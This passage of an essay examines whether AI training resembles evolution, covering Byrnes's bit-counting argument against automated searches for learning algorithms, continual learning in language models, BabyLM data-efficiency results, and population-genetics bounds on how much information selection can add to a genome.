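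If each trial takes a month and trials run one after another, ten years allow 120 trials. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and it gives a full bit only if passing and failing were equally likely beforehand. Ten years of trials therefore yield at most 120 bits, enough to store a fifteen-letter word. If only one candidate in a hundred passes, each result gives about 0.08 bits on average, and the total drops to about 10 bits.

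With 120 bits, a search could set twelve adjustable numbers to about one part in a thousand each, but it couldn't specify a substantial program. A learning algorithm of a thousand lines, compressed to ten bytes a line, contains 80,000 bits, and a search that gained one bit a month would take more than 6,000 years to gain that many. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because many different programs might work and the search needs to find only one. But one bit per trial is generous, since it assumes that every trial rules out half of the remaining candidates. If the search tried random programs until one passed, 120 trials would probably fail unless something like one program in a hundred worked.

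Byrnes himself speaks of "dozens of bits", and concludes that an outer search with so little information can only tune settings within a narrow range of algorithms that people have designed. AlphaStar's training, by contrast, could produce a complicated inner algorithm because it drew on many gigabytes of information from the agents' moves. Byrnes also doubts that programmers would wait decades while a search made slow edits one at a time. He thinks they would instead, as engineers ordinarily do, look at each run, form a hypothesis about what went wrong and test it on something small.

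The calculation assumes that trials run one at a time, but they could run in parallel. Running 10,000 at once would produce 1.2 million results in ten years, though it would require 10,000 attempts at training an AGI every month. Each batch would still take a month, and the next could build on its results only after it finished. If the search keeps the single best of 10,000 candidates each month, it gains about 13 bits a month, or 1,600 bits in ten years, which is only a fiftieth of the information in the thousand-line program. Keeping and recombining many good candidates could yield more.

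A trial can also return more than a pass or a fail. A score with a thousand distinguishable levels carries up to 10 bits, which raises the ten-year total for one-at-a-time trials to as much as 1,200 bits. The full record of a run contains far more, including what the system learned, when it learned it and where it got stuck. An engineer can use this record, but natural selection doesn't. A gradient would help even more, but computing it would require tracing the effect of each setting through a month of learning. Richer feedback therefore weakens the case against automated search in general more than the case against a search like natural selection.

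Small trials are the most practical way around the problem. If testing an idea on a small network takes an hour, about 88,000 trials can be run in sequence in ten years. But the ideas that help small networks may not be the ones that matter for large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its small-scale experiments on the main innovations of that period could account for less than a tenfold gain. A summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations that help more as training computation grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also finds that many past improvements had this property.

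A search that ranked ideas by their results on small networks could therefore have undervalued the most important ones. It could do better by testing each idea at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend, but this would require more runs. Human researchers have the same problem, though they can sometimes understand why an idea should work at a larger scale before testing it there.

### Keeping what a trial has learned

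The remaining three cases avoid starting from nothing. In Case 3, the inner algorithm can learn from scratch, but programmers usually copy its knowledge into the next version to save time. Byrnes thinks this is perfectly reasonable, but that people must design the format in which the system stores knowledge so that they can move it from one learner to another. The format then determines much of how the AI works, and the search is again tuning a human design.

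A reader asked why a search couldn't be allowed to copy chunks of a parent's learned brain into its offspring. Byrnes answered that if nobody knows which parts hold knowledge and which do the learning, the search has to identify them by scrambling different parts and testing what breaks. He expects this to be slow and error-prone, especially if some parts do both jobs. This makes the approach harder in practice but doesn't prove that it must fail.

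In Case 4, people build the starting knowledge directly. Byrnes rejects the evolution analogy here for the same reason as in Case 3, since whoever builds the knowledge also has to design its format.

In Case 5, the outer search produces an inner algorithm that already contains a great deal of knowledge and can keep learning without limit. Byrnes knows of no animal like this, because he thinks animals are born with instincts but without knowledge in the usual sense. He accepts that such an algorithm is possible, since a snapshot of an adult brain, run forward on a computer, would be one. But he has two doubts about whether training would produce one.

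Byrnes first questions how training would reward learning rather than prior knowledge. A system that must read a biology textbook and answer questions about it can succeed by learning from the book or by already having the knowledge, and the more it has at the start, the less it gains from learning. Evolution didn't have this problem, because a genome can't supply a brain with terabytes of knowledge at birth, so the brain has to learn. But training can reward learning if it uses facts that change from one episode to the next. In Gwern's T-shaped maze, for example, the network can't use prior knowledge to work out which arm holds the reward. Ordinary text has a similar effect, since a model can learn the names and habits of a new story's characters only from the story. This answers Byrnes's question, but a short story rewards only a little learning.

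Byrnes's second doubt is that developers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice. Gradient descent would have to build up an understanding of the world during training, and the trained model would then have to do the same by a different method. He expects developers to get the first method working and then leave it running, which is Case 1. But he says Case 5 is probably the weakest link in this part of his argument, and he grants that if Case 5 happened, the evolution analogy would plausibly be right.

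### Learning that nobody designed

Language models already do some of what Case 5 requires. GPT-3 could learn in context, although nobody had designed a method for it. Several readers cited this as an objection to Byrnes's claim that people had invented every learning algorithm. He added a note to the essay admitting that the trained GPT-3 model is a learning algorithm in a sense, but he didn't think it was the right kind to become an AGI by itself.

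In the discussion, Byrnes gave the example of someone who takes a job repairing bicycles. They gradually learn thousands of connected facts about how a chain looks, feels and moves, and their brain stores these facts so that the right one comes to mind when it's needed. Byrnes doubted that a model could do this with its temporary memory or with written notes. A reader named Rohin saw no reason why an AI couldn't learn linear algebra by editing an external memory instead of its parameters. Byrnes replied that such a memory would lack the necessary structure. He said that if a successor of GPT-3 did become an AGI, he would expect someone to have added a way for it to keep updating its parameters.

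When readers pointed to experiments in which a search had found learning rules, including work by Co-Reyes and colleagues, Byrnes answered that people had designed most of the surrounding system. He also conceded that we "might be just a few more outer-loop searches away from AGI", though he doubted it. Another reader thought the slow progress of such searches was a reason to raise the estimated computation for a fully automated approach, perhaps from 10<sup>28</sup> operations to 10<sup>33</sup>, but not to rule it out.

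Five years later, language models are far more capable, but Byrnes still holds the main part of his view. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of a different program as that program teaches itself an Atari game. Engineers then freeze the transformer's parameters. Byrnes thinks the transformer will copy the play in its training data but won't go on to discover better strategies, as the original program could. That program improves by changing its parameters over millions of steps, and he doesn't believe a frozen network can reproduce all those changes in its temporary memory. He also repeats his argument that each trial takes too much computation for a broad search. He says even ambitious searches over learning algorithms specify only about 100 bits, which is tiny compared with the code of a learning algorithm.

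Byrnes proposes a test for language models. Researchers would train a model on text with linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's input and ask it questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, so the model may run out of layers before it reaches the harder ideas. When it produces the next word, it has to start again from the same unfamiliar text.

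One reader agreed that current models would fail the test but thought their successors might pass. A model can write down an explanation of matrices and read it back, so its last layers can pass a conclusion to its first layers through the text. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that it can use easily. Byrnes replied that these notes just give the model more textbook to read. The reader also suggested that AI research may not require so many new concepts, in which case a model that failed the test could still automate it. Nobody had run the experiment at the time. Byrnes cites the billions of dollars that companies spend on pretraining data as a sign that models get their understanding from training, but companies would also buy that data if models could gain understanding in other ways that cost more.

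Other researchers are trying to make models retain what they learn in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei thinks this may be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field mostly treats this as a problem of managing the model's context, and Byrnes complains of this too.

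Some methods combine learning from context with changes to the parameters. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) treats context as "fast" weights and parameters as "slow" ones, and reports needing as little as a third of the data that reinforcement learning on the parameters alone does. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student gets only the task. Training then changes the student's parameters so that its predictions match the teacher's, which moves what the model learned from context into its parameters.

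Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could use self-distillation to keep inventing useful concepts and adding them to their own parameters, though when a reader pressed him he said only that time would tell. If he is wrong, he has underestimated language models, but people would still have designed the rule that updates the parameters. The evolution analogy would also get some support, because the teacher in Shenfeld and colleagues' method can learn from a demonstration only by using an ability that pretraining produced and nobody designed.

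## The case that large-scale training already does evolution's work

A two-year-old who has seen two dogs can recognise a third, whereas a neural network trained from scratch needs thousands of examples. Those who compare pretraining to evolution object when people cite this as proof that networks learn badly, as they often do, because the comparison leaves out the evolution of the child's visual system. For hundreds of millions of years, animals that couldn't tell dangerous animals from harmless ones were more likely to be eaten before they reproduced. The child inherited a visual system from the survivors, and it was already good at sorting animals into kinds before the child saw a dog.

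On this view, gradient descent and natural selection both turn a vast amount of experience into a system that can then learn quickly, so the fair comparison is between a child and a pretrained network. One objection is that children also learn to recognise smartphones, which none of their ancestors saw. One reply is that engineers design phones to suit human eyes and hands. A better reply is that children inherit a general way of seeing objects, which works for phones as well as wolves. If so, what they inherit is much more abstract than a memory of millions of dogs.

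Karpathy told Patel that much of what looks like learning in young animals is really the brain maturing. He also had a practical reason for his view, which came from working on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse in OpenAI's early years. It began by pressing keys at random, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. Such agents work far better now that developers build them on pretrained language models. Karpathy said he has no idea how to run evolution, but that imitating internet documents is feasible.

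Amodei told Patel that the models' need for so much data is a "genuine puzzle" but probably doesn't matter. He places pretraining between evolution and a child's learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Patel asked why companies build so many practice environments for particular programs, such as Slack, if models already learn well in context. Amodei answered that the aim is to make practice broad enough for models to generalise, as GPT-2 did after training on broad web text. If he is right, a new employee doesn't need this practice because evolution and twenty years of life have already supplied the breadth.

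### A hundred million words against eleven trillion

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) uses an estimate that children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year. At the higher rate, a child reaches 100 million words at about fourteen. Current language models typically train on trillions of words, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes. Companies rarely publish how much data their newest models train on, but Patel puts Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, at 15 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so Llama 3 trained on roughly 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many as the fourteen-year-old has heard. For a child who hears only 2 million words a year, the ratio at the same age is about 400,000.

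Our ancestors' experience might fill this gap. Suppose that people have been talking for 300,000 years, about as long as our species has existed, and that a generation lasts 25 years. A child today then has about 12,000 talking ancestors in any one line of descent. If each of them heard 100 million words while growing up, together they heard 1.2 trillion, about a tenth of Llama 3's training text. But selection acted on whole populations. With just 10,000 children in each generation, the total is about a thousand times the size of Llama 3's training text. For vision the totals would be far larger, because eyes are more than 500 million years old.

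These totals show that evolution had plenty of experience to draw on, but not how much of it reached the child. Those 12,000 generations passed on only their genes, not the words they had heard.

The ratio of 110,000 also leaves out most of what happens in a childhood. A child hears the word "dog" while seeing and touching one, and learns from how the dog reacts. Children can also ask about whatever confuses them, and the answer may teach them more than a thousand overheard sentences. But Llama 3 can answer questions about contract law and organic chemistry that almost no fourteen-year-old could. Some of its 11 trillion words went toward that breadth, so a model might need far fewer to match a teenager.

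### What models learn from a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. In its Strict track, researchers train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words. The standard collection includes 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles, with the rest from other conversations and a simplified Wikipedia. A smaller track allows 10 million words. Since 2025, the rules have also limited a Strict model to processing a billion words in total, including repeats. As *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains, processing a thousand-word article ten times counts as ten thousand words.

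Models trained this way do well on grammar. The BLiMP test uses pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and a model passes if it assigns that one a higher probability. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) found that entries from the 2024 round also learned constructions that look the same as others but differ in meaning or structure. So a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, without inheriting any knowledge of language, although its designers chose its architecture after years of experience with other language models.

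The results outside grammar are much weaker. The 2025 entries fell short of both people and the large Llama model on GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, they scored below 60 per cent, while guessing would score 50. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study of conversational norms, such as giving relevant answers, in which Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

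Progress between rounds has been slow. In the 2025 Strict track, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on language tasks, while the organisers' baseline, a retrained version of the previous year's winner, averaged 63.0. Only four teams entered that track, so the result may reflect the size of the competition more than the limits of the method. With 10 million words, the same baseline design scored 57.3, so ten times as much text added less than six points. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese. By 6 May 2026, the best English BLiMP score on that round's leaderboard was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

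Attempts to add the sensory input that a word count leaves out have mostly failed. No entry beat the baselines in the 2024 track that combined text with pictures, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) called the use of visual information a significant challenge for current architectures. The track drew a single entry in 2025, which averaged 26.7 on the vision tasks against 49.7 for the better baseline. These results don't show that sight is of little help to a child, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for watching someone use a cup. The organisers also concede that the image data they supplied, which another network had already processed, may have held the entrants back.

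In 2025 the organisers added a track in which a small model could practise with a teacher. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story and a Llama model graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model scored 37.6 overall, hardly better than the baseline's 37.3 and below the 43.5 of the best Strict baseline, which had no teacher. Even a large gain would have been hard to interpret, because the teacher had trained on trillions of words and its grades could pass on some of what it had learned.

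### Getting more out of the same text

The BabyLM rules limit how often a model can go over its text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, removed that limit and asked how good a model could get from a fixed body of text if computing power were unlimited. The question matters commercially because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's estimate of the number of words a person takes in by adulthood.

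The usual ways to spend extra computation are to repeat the training text or enlarge the network. When Kim and colleagues took either too far, the network began to memorise its training data and got worse at predicting new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling every parameter towards zero, so that a parameter stays large only if it keeps helping the network fit the data. The best setting for the largest networks was about thirty times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, larger networks consistently did better than smaller ones.

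They then trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. The average of three 300-million-parameter networks beat the best result they projected for a single network of unlimited size. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a single network tends to settle on one of several useful clues in the data, while separate networks settle on different ones.

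To express these gains as an amount of data, Kim and colleagues calculated how much text the standard method would need for the same result. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), which uses the same yardstick, gives the predicted loss of the standard method as

1.30 / *D*<sup>0.23</sup> + 1.89,

where *D* is the number of training tokens in billions. With 200 million tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 3.77. Kim and colleagues estimated that unlimited numbers of unlimited-size networks would reach 3.17 from the same text. Solving for *D* shows that the standard method would need a little over a billion tokens to match this, and their own calculation puts the gain at 5.17 times. The best system they actually built, five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times as much data. Their fitted curves suggest that the advantage stays about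 the same with more text, but they tested it only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

The gains also showed up outside text prediction. On three question-answering tests that the researchers had not used until the end of the project, the best group of networks scored 9 per cent higher on average than the best model without the extra weight decay. A single small network trained on the original text mixed with text generated by eight other networks kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

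Later work has added smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained networks to predict the next word both from normal text and from copies with random words hidden, which makes memorising harder. On top of strong weight decay, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times the data. They also re-examined an earlier finding that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, beat ordinary models when text is scarce. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. When both had strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

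Researchers also use computation to make new text from old. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) covers repetition, paraphrase and text generated by other models in a single scaling law, with a term for how effective each is. A gain from generated text is relevant to the comparison with children only if the model that generated it had no extra training data. Kim and colleagues meet this condition because the networks that generated their text were trained on the same 200 million tokens.

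A fivefold gain is valuable to a company that is running out of text, but it would take about seven independent gains of that size to close a 110,000-fold gap. We would expect such a gap if networks need so much text because they inherit so little, or if, as Byrnes thinks, people haven't yet found the right learning algorithm. Kim and colleagues' results hint that the brain may also learn from little data partly because it is so large. Their largest single network had seven parameters for every token of text. The cortex has over 100 trillion connections, or about 500,000 for each of the 200 million tokens. A connection isn't the same as a parameter, and the senses supply far more than words, but no language model has come near that ratio.

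### What could fit in a genome

The strongest objection to this view, raised by Patel and Byrnes, is the small size of the genome. It stores less than a gigabyte, and has to specify the rest of the body, including organs such as the liver, as well as the brain. The parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. When Patel raised this point, Karpathy agreed that "miraculous compression" must be going on. Newborns also don't behave as if they had inherited anything like a pretrained model. They know no words of their parents' language, whereas pretraining supplies vocabulary, facts and long stretches of memorized text.

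The best reply is that evolution could have stored a *prior*, a set of built-in assumptions about what the world is likely to be like, rather than any knowledge. A prior can be tiny and still greatly reduce the data needed for learning. Suppose an image-recognition network takes in a picture of 100 by 100 pixels and produces a map of the same size that marks the edges. If every pixel can affect every point on the map separately, the network has 100 million parameters to learn, and it must learn what an edge looks like again at every location. A convolutional network is built on the assumption that an edge looks the same everywhere, so it can use a single pattern of nine parameters across the whole picture. A programmer can write that assumption in one line. The genome could do something similar by specifying which patch of cortex receives signals from the eyes and how its cells connect to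 their neighbours.

Evolution could also have stored a curriculum, a set of tendencies that steer a child towards useful experience. Newborns prefer to look at faces, toddlers repeat actions that produce interesting results, and a long childhood gives them time to learn from both habits. These tendencies take little information to specify because the child's surroundings supply the content. The BabyLM results give this idea little support so far. Arranging the text from easy to hard was again a popular approach in 2025, but changes to the architecture or the training task worked better. However, sorting a fixed set of text only weakly resembles how a child chooses what to look at next.

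This reply answers the objection about size, but it weakens the comparison between evolution and pretraining. If what evolution passed on was compact and general, the millions of dogs our ancestors encountered matter only as part of the search that found it, and a child's inheritance isn't much like the contents of a pretrained network. The reply also brings the view closer to Byrnes's, since both sides can then agree that a newborn has a small, powerful learner and disagree about whether pretraining on trillions of words is a sensible way to get one.

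Some evidence suggests that pretraining produces a basic learner early on. The BabyLM organisers had hoped to test models by putting instructions in their input, but concluded that 100 million words is too little for robust in-context learning. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that the internal mechanism it requires develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 20 to 40 childhoods' worth of words, but a tiny fraction of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. The rest of the text must have gone into knowledge, better ways of learning, or both. Karpathy suspects that the knowledge gets in the way. He wants researchers to find a way to remove most of it and keep what he calls a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

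Other evidence counts against the claim that pretraining puts a network on equal terms with a child. Kim and colleagues also took a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens and working together slightly outscored a single model trained on 73 billion with the standard settings, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But 4 billion tokens is still twenty times the number of words a person takes in by adulthood, and nearly all the text was about mathematics. The eight models then solved only 53 per cent of a set of school-level word problems. A larger model would have done better, and in-context learning may be the fairer comparison, but by this measure pretraining hadn't given the network anything like a pupil's ability to learn.

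A more direct test would compress a pretrained model into a starting state smaller than the genome, grow a new network from it, and train that network on 100 million words. Even a small starting state could still contain many facts from pretraining, since a gigabyte can hold the text of a thousand books. The test would therefore have to use a subject that was absent from the original pretraining text, as in Byrnes's proposal about linear algebra. If the new network learned the subject about as quickly as a person, pretraining would have found a compact prior of the kind that evolution might have stored. If its advantage disappeared when those facts couldn't help, pretraining would mainly have supplied knowledge and would be a poor comparison to evolution.

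Testing whether a child's experience acts as a curriculum would require recordings of what children see, hear and do. Researchers could train one network from scratch on a child's experience in its original order and another on the same material shuffled. If the first learned much more, that would show that the order matters. If neither came close to the child, the child's advantage could come from an inherited prior or from the freedom to act. To tell which, researchers would need a network that could choose its own experience.

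## How much information and computation evolution used

Whether evolution could have given newborns a useful prior depends partly on how much information selection can add to a genome, and how fast. Geneticists have proposed limits on that speed since the 1960s, but the highest is more than 100,000 times the lowest, mostly because geneticists make different assumptions about sex and how genes combine. The amount of computation evolution used to find that information is at least as uncertain.

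### One bit for every halving

Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities. If one in *n* offspring survives to breed, selection has picked one possibility out of *n*, which supplies at most log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, two of whom survive. That is one child in eight, so selection supplies at most 3 bits per generation. He estimates roughly 1 bit per generation for mammals.

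We can check the rule in a population that reproduces asexually. Suppose one individual in 1,024 has the best genotype and half of each generation survives. Even if every carrier survives, the genotype can only double its share each generation, so it needs at least ten generations to take over. Selecting a one-in-1,024 genotype corresponds to gaining 10 bits of information, so the population gains at most one bit per generation on average.

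On this argument, the whole gene pool has to share that bit, because mutations compete for the same limited number of deaths. If one mutation gives its carriers 50 per cent more offspring and another gives 1 per cent more, animals with only the weaker mutation will often lose out to animals with only the stronger one.

*No Speed Limit For Evolution*, an essay on a personal website, objects that the limit grows with the logarithm of the selection pressure, and that some organisms are under very strong pressure. If one egg in a million survives, the limit is about 20 bits. But many of those deaths may be due to luck. If currents and predators remove all but a thousand of the eggs at random, and the best of that thousand survives, selection has supplied only 10 bits.

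Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, made an early estimate of the actual rate at which natural selection accumulates genetic information. He measured information by how unlikely a genotype would be to arise by chance, and showed that it builds up in proportion to the "substitutional load", the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. He put this load at 0.199 in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated a total on the order of 10<sup>8</sup> bits (about 12 megabytes) over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, which is consistent with that rate if a generation lasts about a year.

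In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), R. P. Worden reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He argued that selection on part of an organism limits how fast genetic information about that part can grow, typically to a small fraction of a bit per generation. He believed the limit also held for sexually reproducing species.

### Why recombination can raise the limit

The physicist David MacKay disagreed with Worden about how sexual reproduction affects the rate at which a population gains information. In work from 1999 that he later included in a textbook, he found that a population gains up to roughly one bit per generation if mutation is its only source of variation. If recombination supplies the variation, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the size of the genome.

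In a simple model, a genome has 10,000 positions, each either good or bad, and fitness depends only on the number of good ones. In a random population, individuals have 5,000 good positions on average, and nearly all have between 4,900 and 5,100. If only the better half breed, the parents average about 5,040. Without recombination, their offspring are copies of them, so selection soon uses up the variation, and further improvement depends on new mutations. With recombination, each child inherits each position at random from one parent or the other. The children still average 5,040 but vary almost as much as the previous generation did, so selection can raise the average by nearly 40 again.

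In a very large population, almost every position would be good after about 200 generations. By then, selection would have specified 10,000 bits, an average of 50 per generation, even though half of the offspring survived each time. The doubling rule doesn't apply, because recombination keeps creating genotypes that none of the parents had.

Worden later replied that MacKay's model is too unrealistic to apply to any living thing, because it assumes that each position adds to fitness independently. A better lens may be useless without a better retina, and recombination can separate the variants that produce them. Parents also pass on chromosomes in long pieces rather than shuffling every position separately, so a good variant is often inherited with harmful ones nearby. Real populations should therefore gain less than √*G* bits. But many traits, such as height, depend on thousands of variants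 whose effects roughly add up, so Worden's objection doesn't restore his own limit.

Yudkowsky had a similar difficulty with a related calculation. Copying errors keep adding harmful mutations to the genome, and he reasoned that removing each one takes, on average, one death or failure to breed. Assuming one error per 100 million letters and one bit of selection per generation, he concluded that selection could maintain at most about 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. His later simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not confirm this. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might allow the whole human genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky asked readers not to cite his calculation, though he still thought about one bit per generation fitted the observed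 pace of evolution. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* suggests that Worden's limit may need extra conditions or may be wrong.

### A more general bound

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a bound that explains much of the disagreement. They imagine running evolution many times with selection and many times without it, and measure how different the two sets of outcomes are. If selection forces the same letter into a position every time, that position holds 2 bits. If it only makes one letter slightly more likely, the position holds a small fraction of a bit, but millions of such positions can together hold a lot of information.

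In one generation, the information in a population can grow by at most

*k* × *N* × *C*,

where *N* is the population size and *C* is the cost of selection. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how strongly fitness affects who becomes a parent, and if one in *n* offspring survives to breed, it is at most log<sub>2</sub>(*n*). The new bound is therefore about *N* times as high as the old one.

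The old limits are right for very strong selection. Suppose one individual in a population of 1,000 has a new mutation, and only that individual may breed. The mutation takes over at once. Without selection, it would have had a one-in-1,000 chance of taking over, so the outcome is worth about 10 bits, and *C* is also about 10 bits. Choosing the same mutant as the parent of every child supplies the same information a thousand times. Under weak selection, different children mostly have different parents, whose small advantages can change the odds at many positions at once. In the best case, a population gains *N* bits for each bit of *C*.

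Weak selection also maintains more information for the amount of selection applied. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 freely recombining positions, where each good variant raised fitness by 1 per cent. Selection amounting to 0.0012 bits per generation maintained only about 0.09 bits at each position, but 88 bits in total. Their formula for weak selection predicts that in large populations the information maintained per unit of selection grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which matches the earlier result from Wei Dai's program.

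Real populations may stay far below these upper limits. Hledík and colleagues give the example of a population with an effective size of 10,000, in which selection for new information has a modest cost of 0.03 bits. Such a population could fill a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone earlier adaptations.

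### What selection could have added since the apes

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago. At 25 years per generation, seven million years is 280,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Bits per generation | Total over 280,000 generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
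| Kimura | Better versions of genes replace older ones at his standard cost | 0.29 | 10 kilobytes |
| Simple limit | Half of the offspring breed, and luck plays no part | 1 | 35 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' illustration | Weak selection on a great many positions in a population of 10,000 | 600 | 21 megabytes |
| MacKay | Every position affects fitness independently and recombines freely | about 77,000 | 2.7 gigabytes |

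The last total is more than three times what the genome can hold, so MacKay's formula sets no useful limit here. At that rate, selection could have specified every letter of the genome in about two million years.

Comparing the genomes suggests a lower ceiling. Humans and chimpanzees differ at some 35 million single DNA letters, and about half of those changes happened on the human side. At 2 bits each, the human changes come to about 4 megabytes even if selection chose every one, and most were probably neutral. Inserted, deleted and duplicated stretches would add something to this total. A reasonable range is therefore about ten kilobytes to a few megabytes, which covers changes to our feet, skin, gut and immune system as well as the brain.

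Thirty-five kilobytes is about the size of a compressed program of 3,500 lines. If selection added no more than that, the step from ape to human was a small set of changes to an elaborate design. Those changes worked only in combination with everything the ape's genome already specified, so engineers may need to write more than 3,500 lines.

Many letters in a genome can matter even if selection supplied only a little information. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagined a program that grows mostly at random while its author can choose only a limited number of bits. Most of the finished program could still be useful, because the chosen bits interact with the random ones. Yudkowsky agreed that a genome can gain useful letters faster than it gains information. For example, when a gene is copied and one copy then mutates, the organism may gain a whole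 new protein from a few selected changes.

### From genome to brain

The genome's 0.8 gigabytes are about 6 billion bits. Even if every bit described the brain, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. *Lost in translation* makes the same comparison, conservatively assuming that each synapse needs at least one bit, and concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone.

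In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and argued that it could be an advantage. Many animals can do things like swim or build a web soon after birth, so the genome must specify some working circuits. It cannot list every connection, at least in a large brain, so it must contain rules for making them. Zador suggested that fitting those rules into a small genome favours wiring that works in many situations.

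A genome has room to list every connection in a brain only if the brain is small. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a complete table of their connections would take at most 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome holds about 200 million. The human genome is only about ten times larger, but a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10<sup>15</sup> bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome holds.

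Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested the idea with two artificial networks. A large network performs a task, and a small "genomic" network generates the large one. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training alternates between the two networks. The large network is trained on the task, the genomic network learns to approximate the resulting connections, and the large network starts again from that approximation.

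The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network had about 600,000 parameters and reached 98 per cent accuracy with ordinary training. A genomic network 322 times smaller generated a version of it that scored 94 per cent before any training. When the genomic network was 1,038 times smaller than the large one, the untrained version still scored 79 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Shuffling the generated connections reduced accuracy to chance, so the genomic network had stored more than the typical range of connection strengths.

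One experiment used a nine-layer network with 1.4 million connections to classify small colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes. After 92-fold compression, the network scored 76 per cent without training, against 89 per cent for a fully trained network. These results show that a short description can specify a network that works from the start. A human cortex would need compression of 100,000-fold or more, although rules that repeat the same circuit many times might compress a larger network much further than 92-fold.

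The evidence that compression helps learning is weaker. The network for colour photographs started at a higher score but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. A network that started with the digit network's compressed connections learned to recognise pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started with random connections. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that the digits were too simple to teach the network anything general about images.

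Transfer worked better from the photographs to a set of house-number images. The network learned faster when it inherited its first one or two layers in compressed form than when it inherited them uncompressed. But inheriting compressed versions of the last two layers made learning slower than a random start. Early layers in such networks usually detect simple features that many images share, while late layers are specific to the task. So a bottleneck can pass on a useful prior, but compressing inherited information doesn't by itself make it useful for other tasks.

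These experiments are a small version of the test proposed earlier, which would compress a pretrained language model into less space than a genome. They don't show whether natural selection could find such a compressed description, because Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks with gradient descent, which they chose for efficiency and not as a realistic model of evolution.

### How much each update can learn

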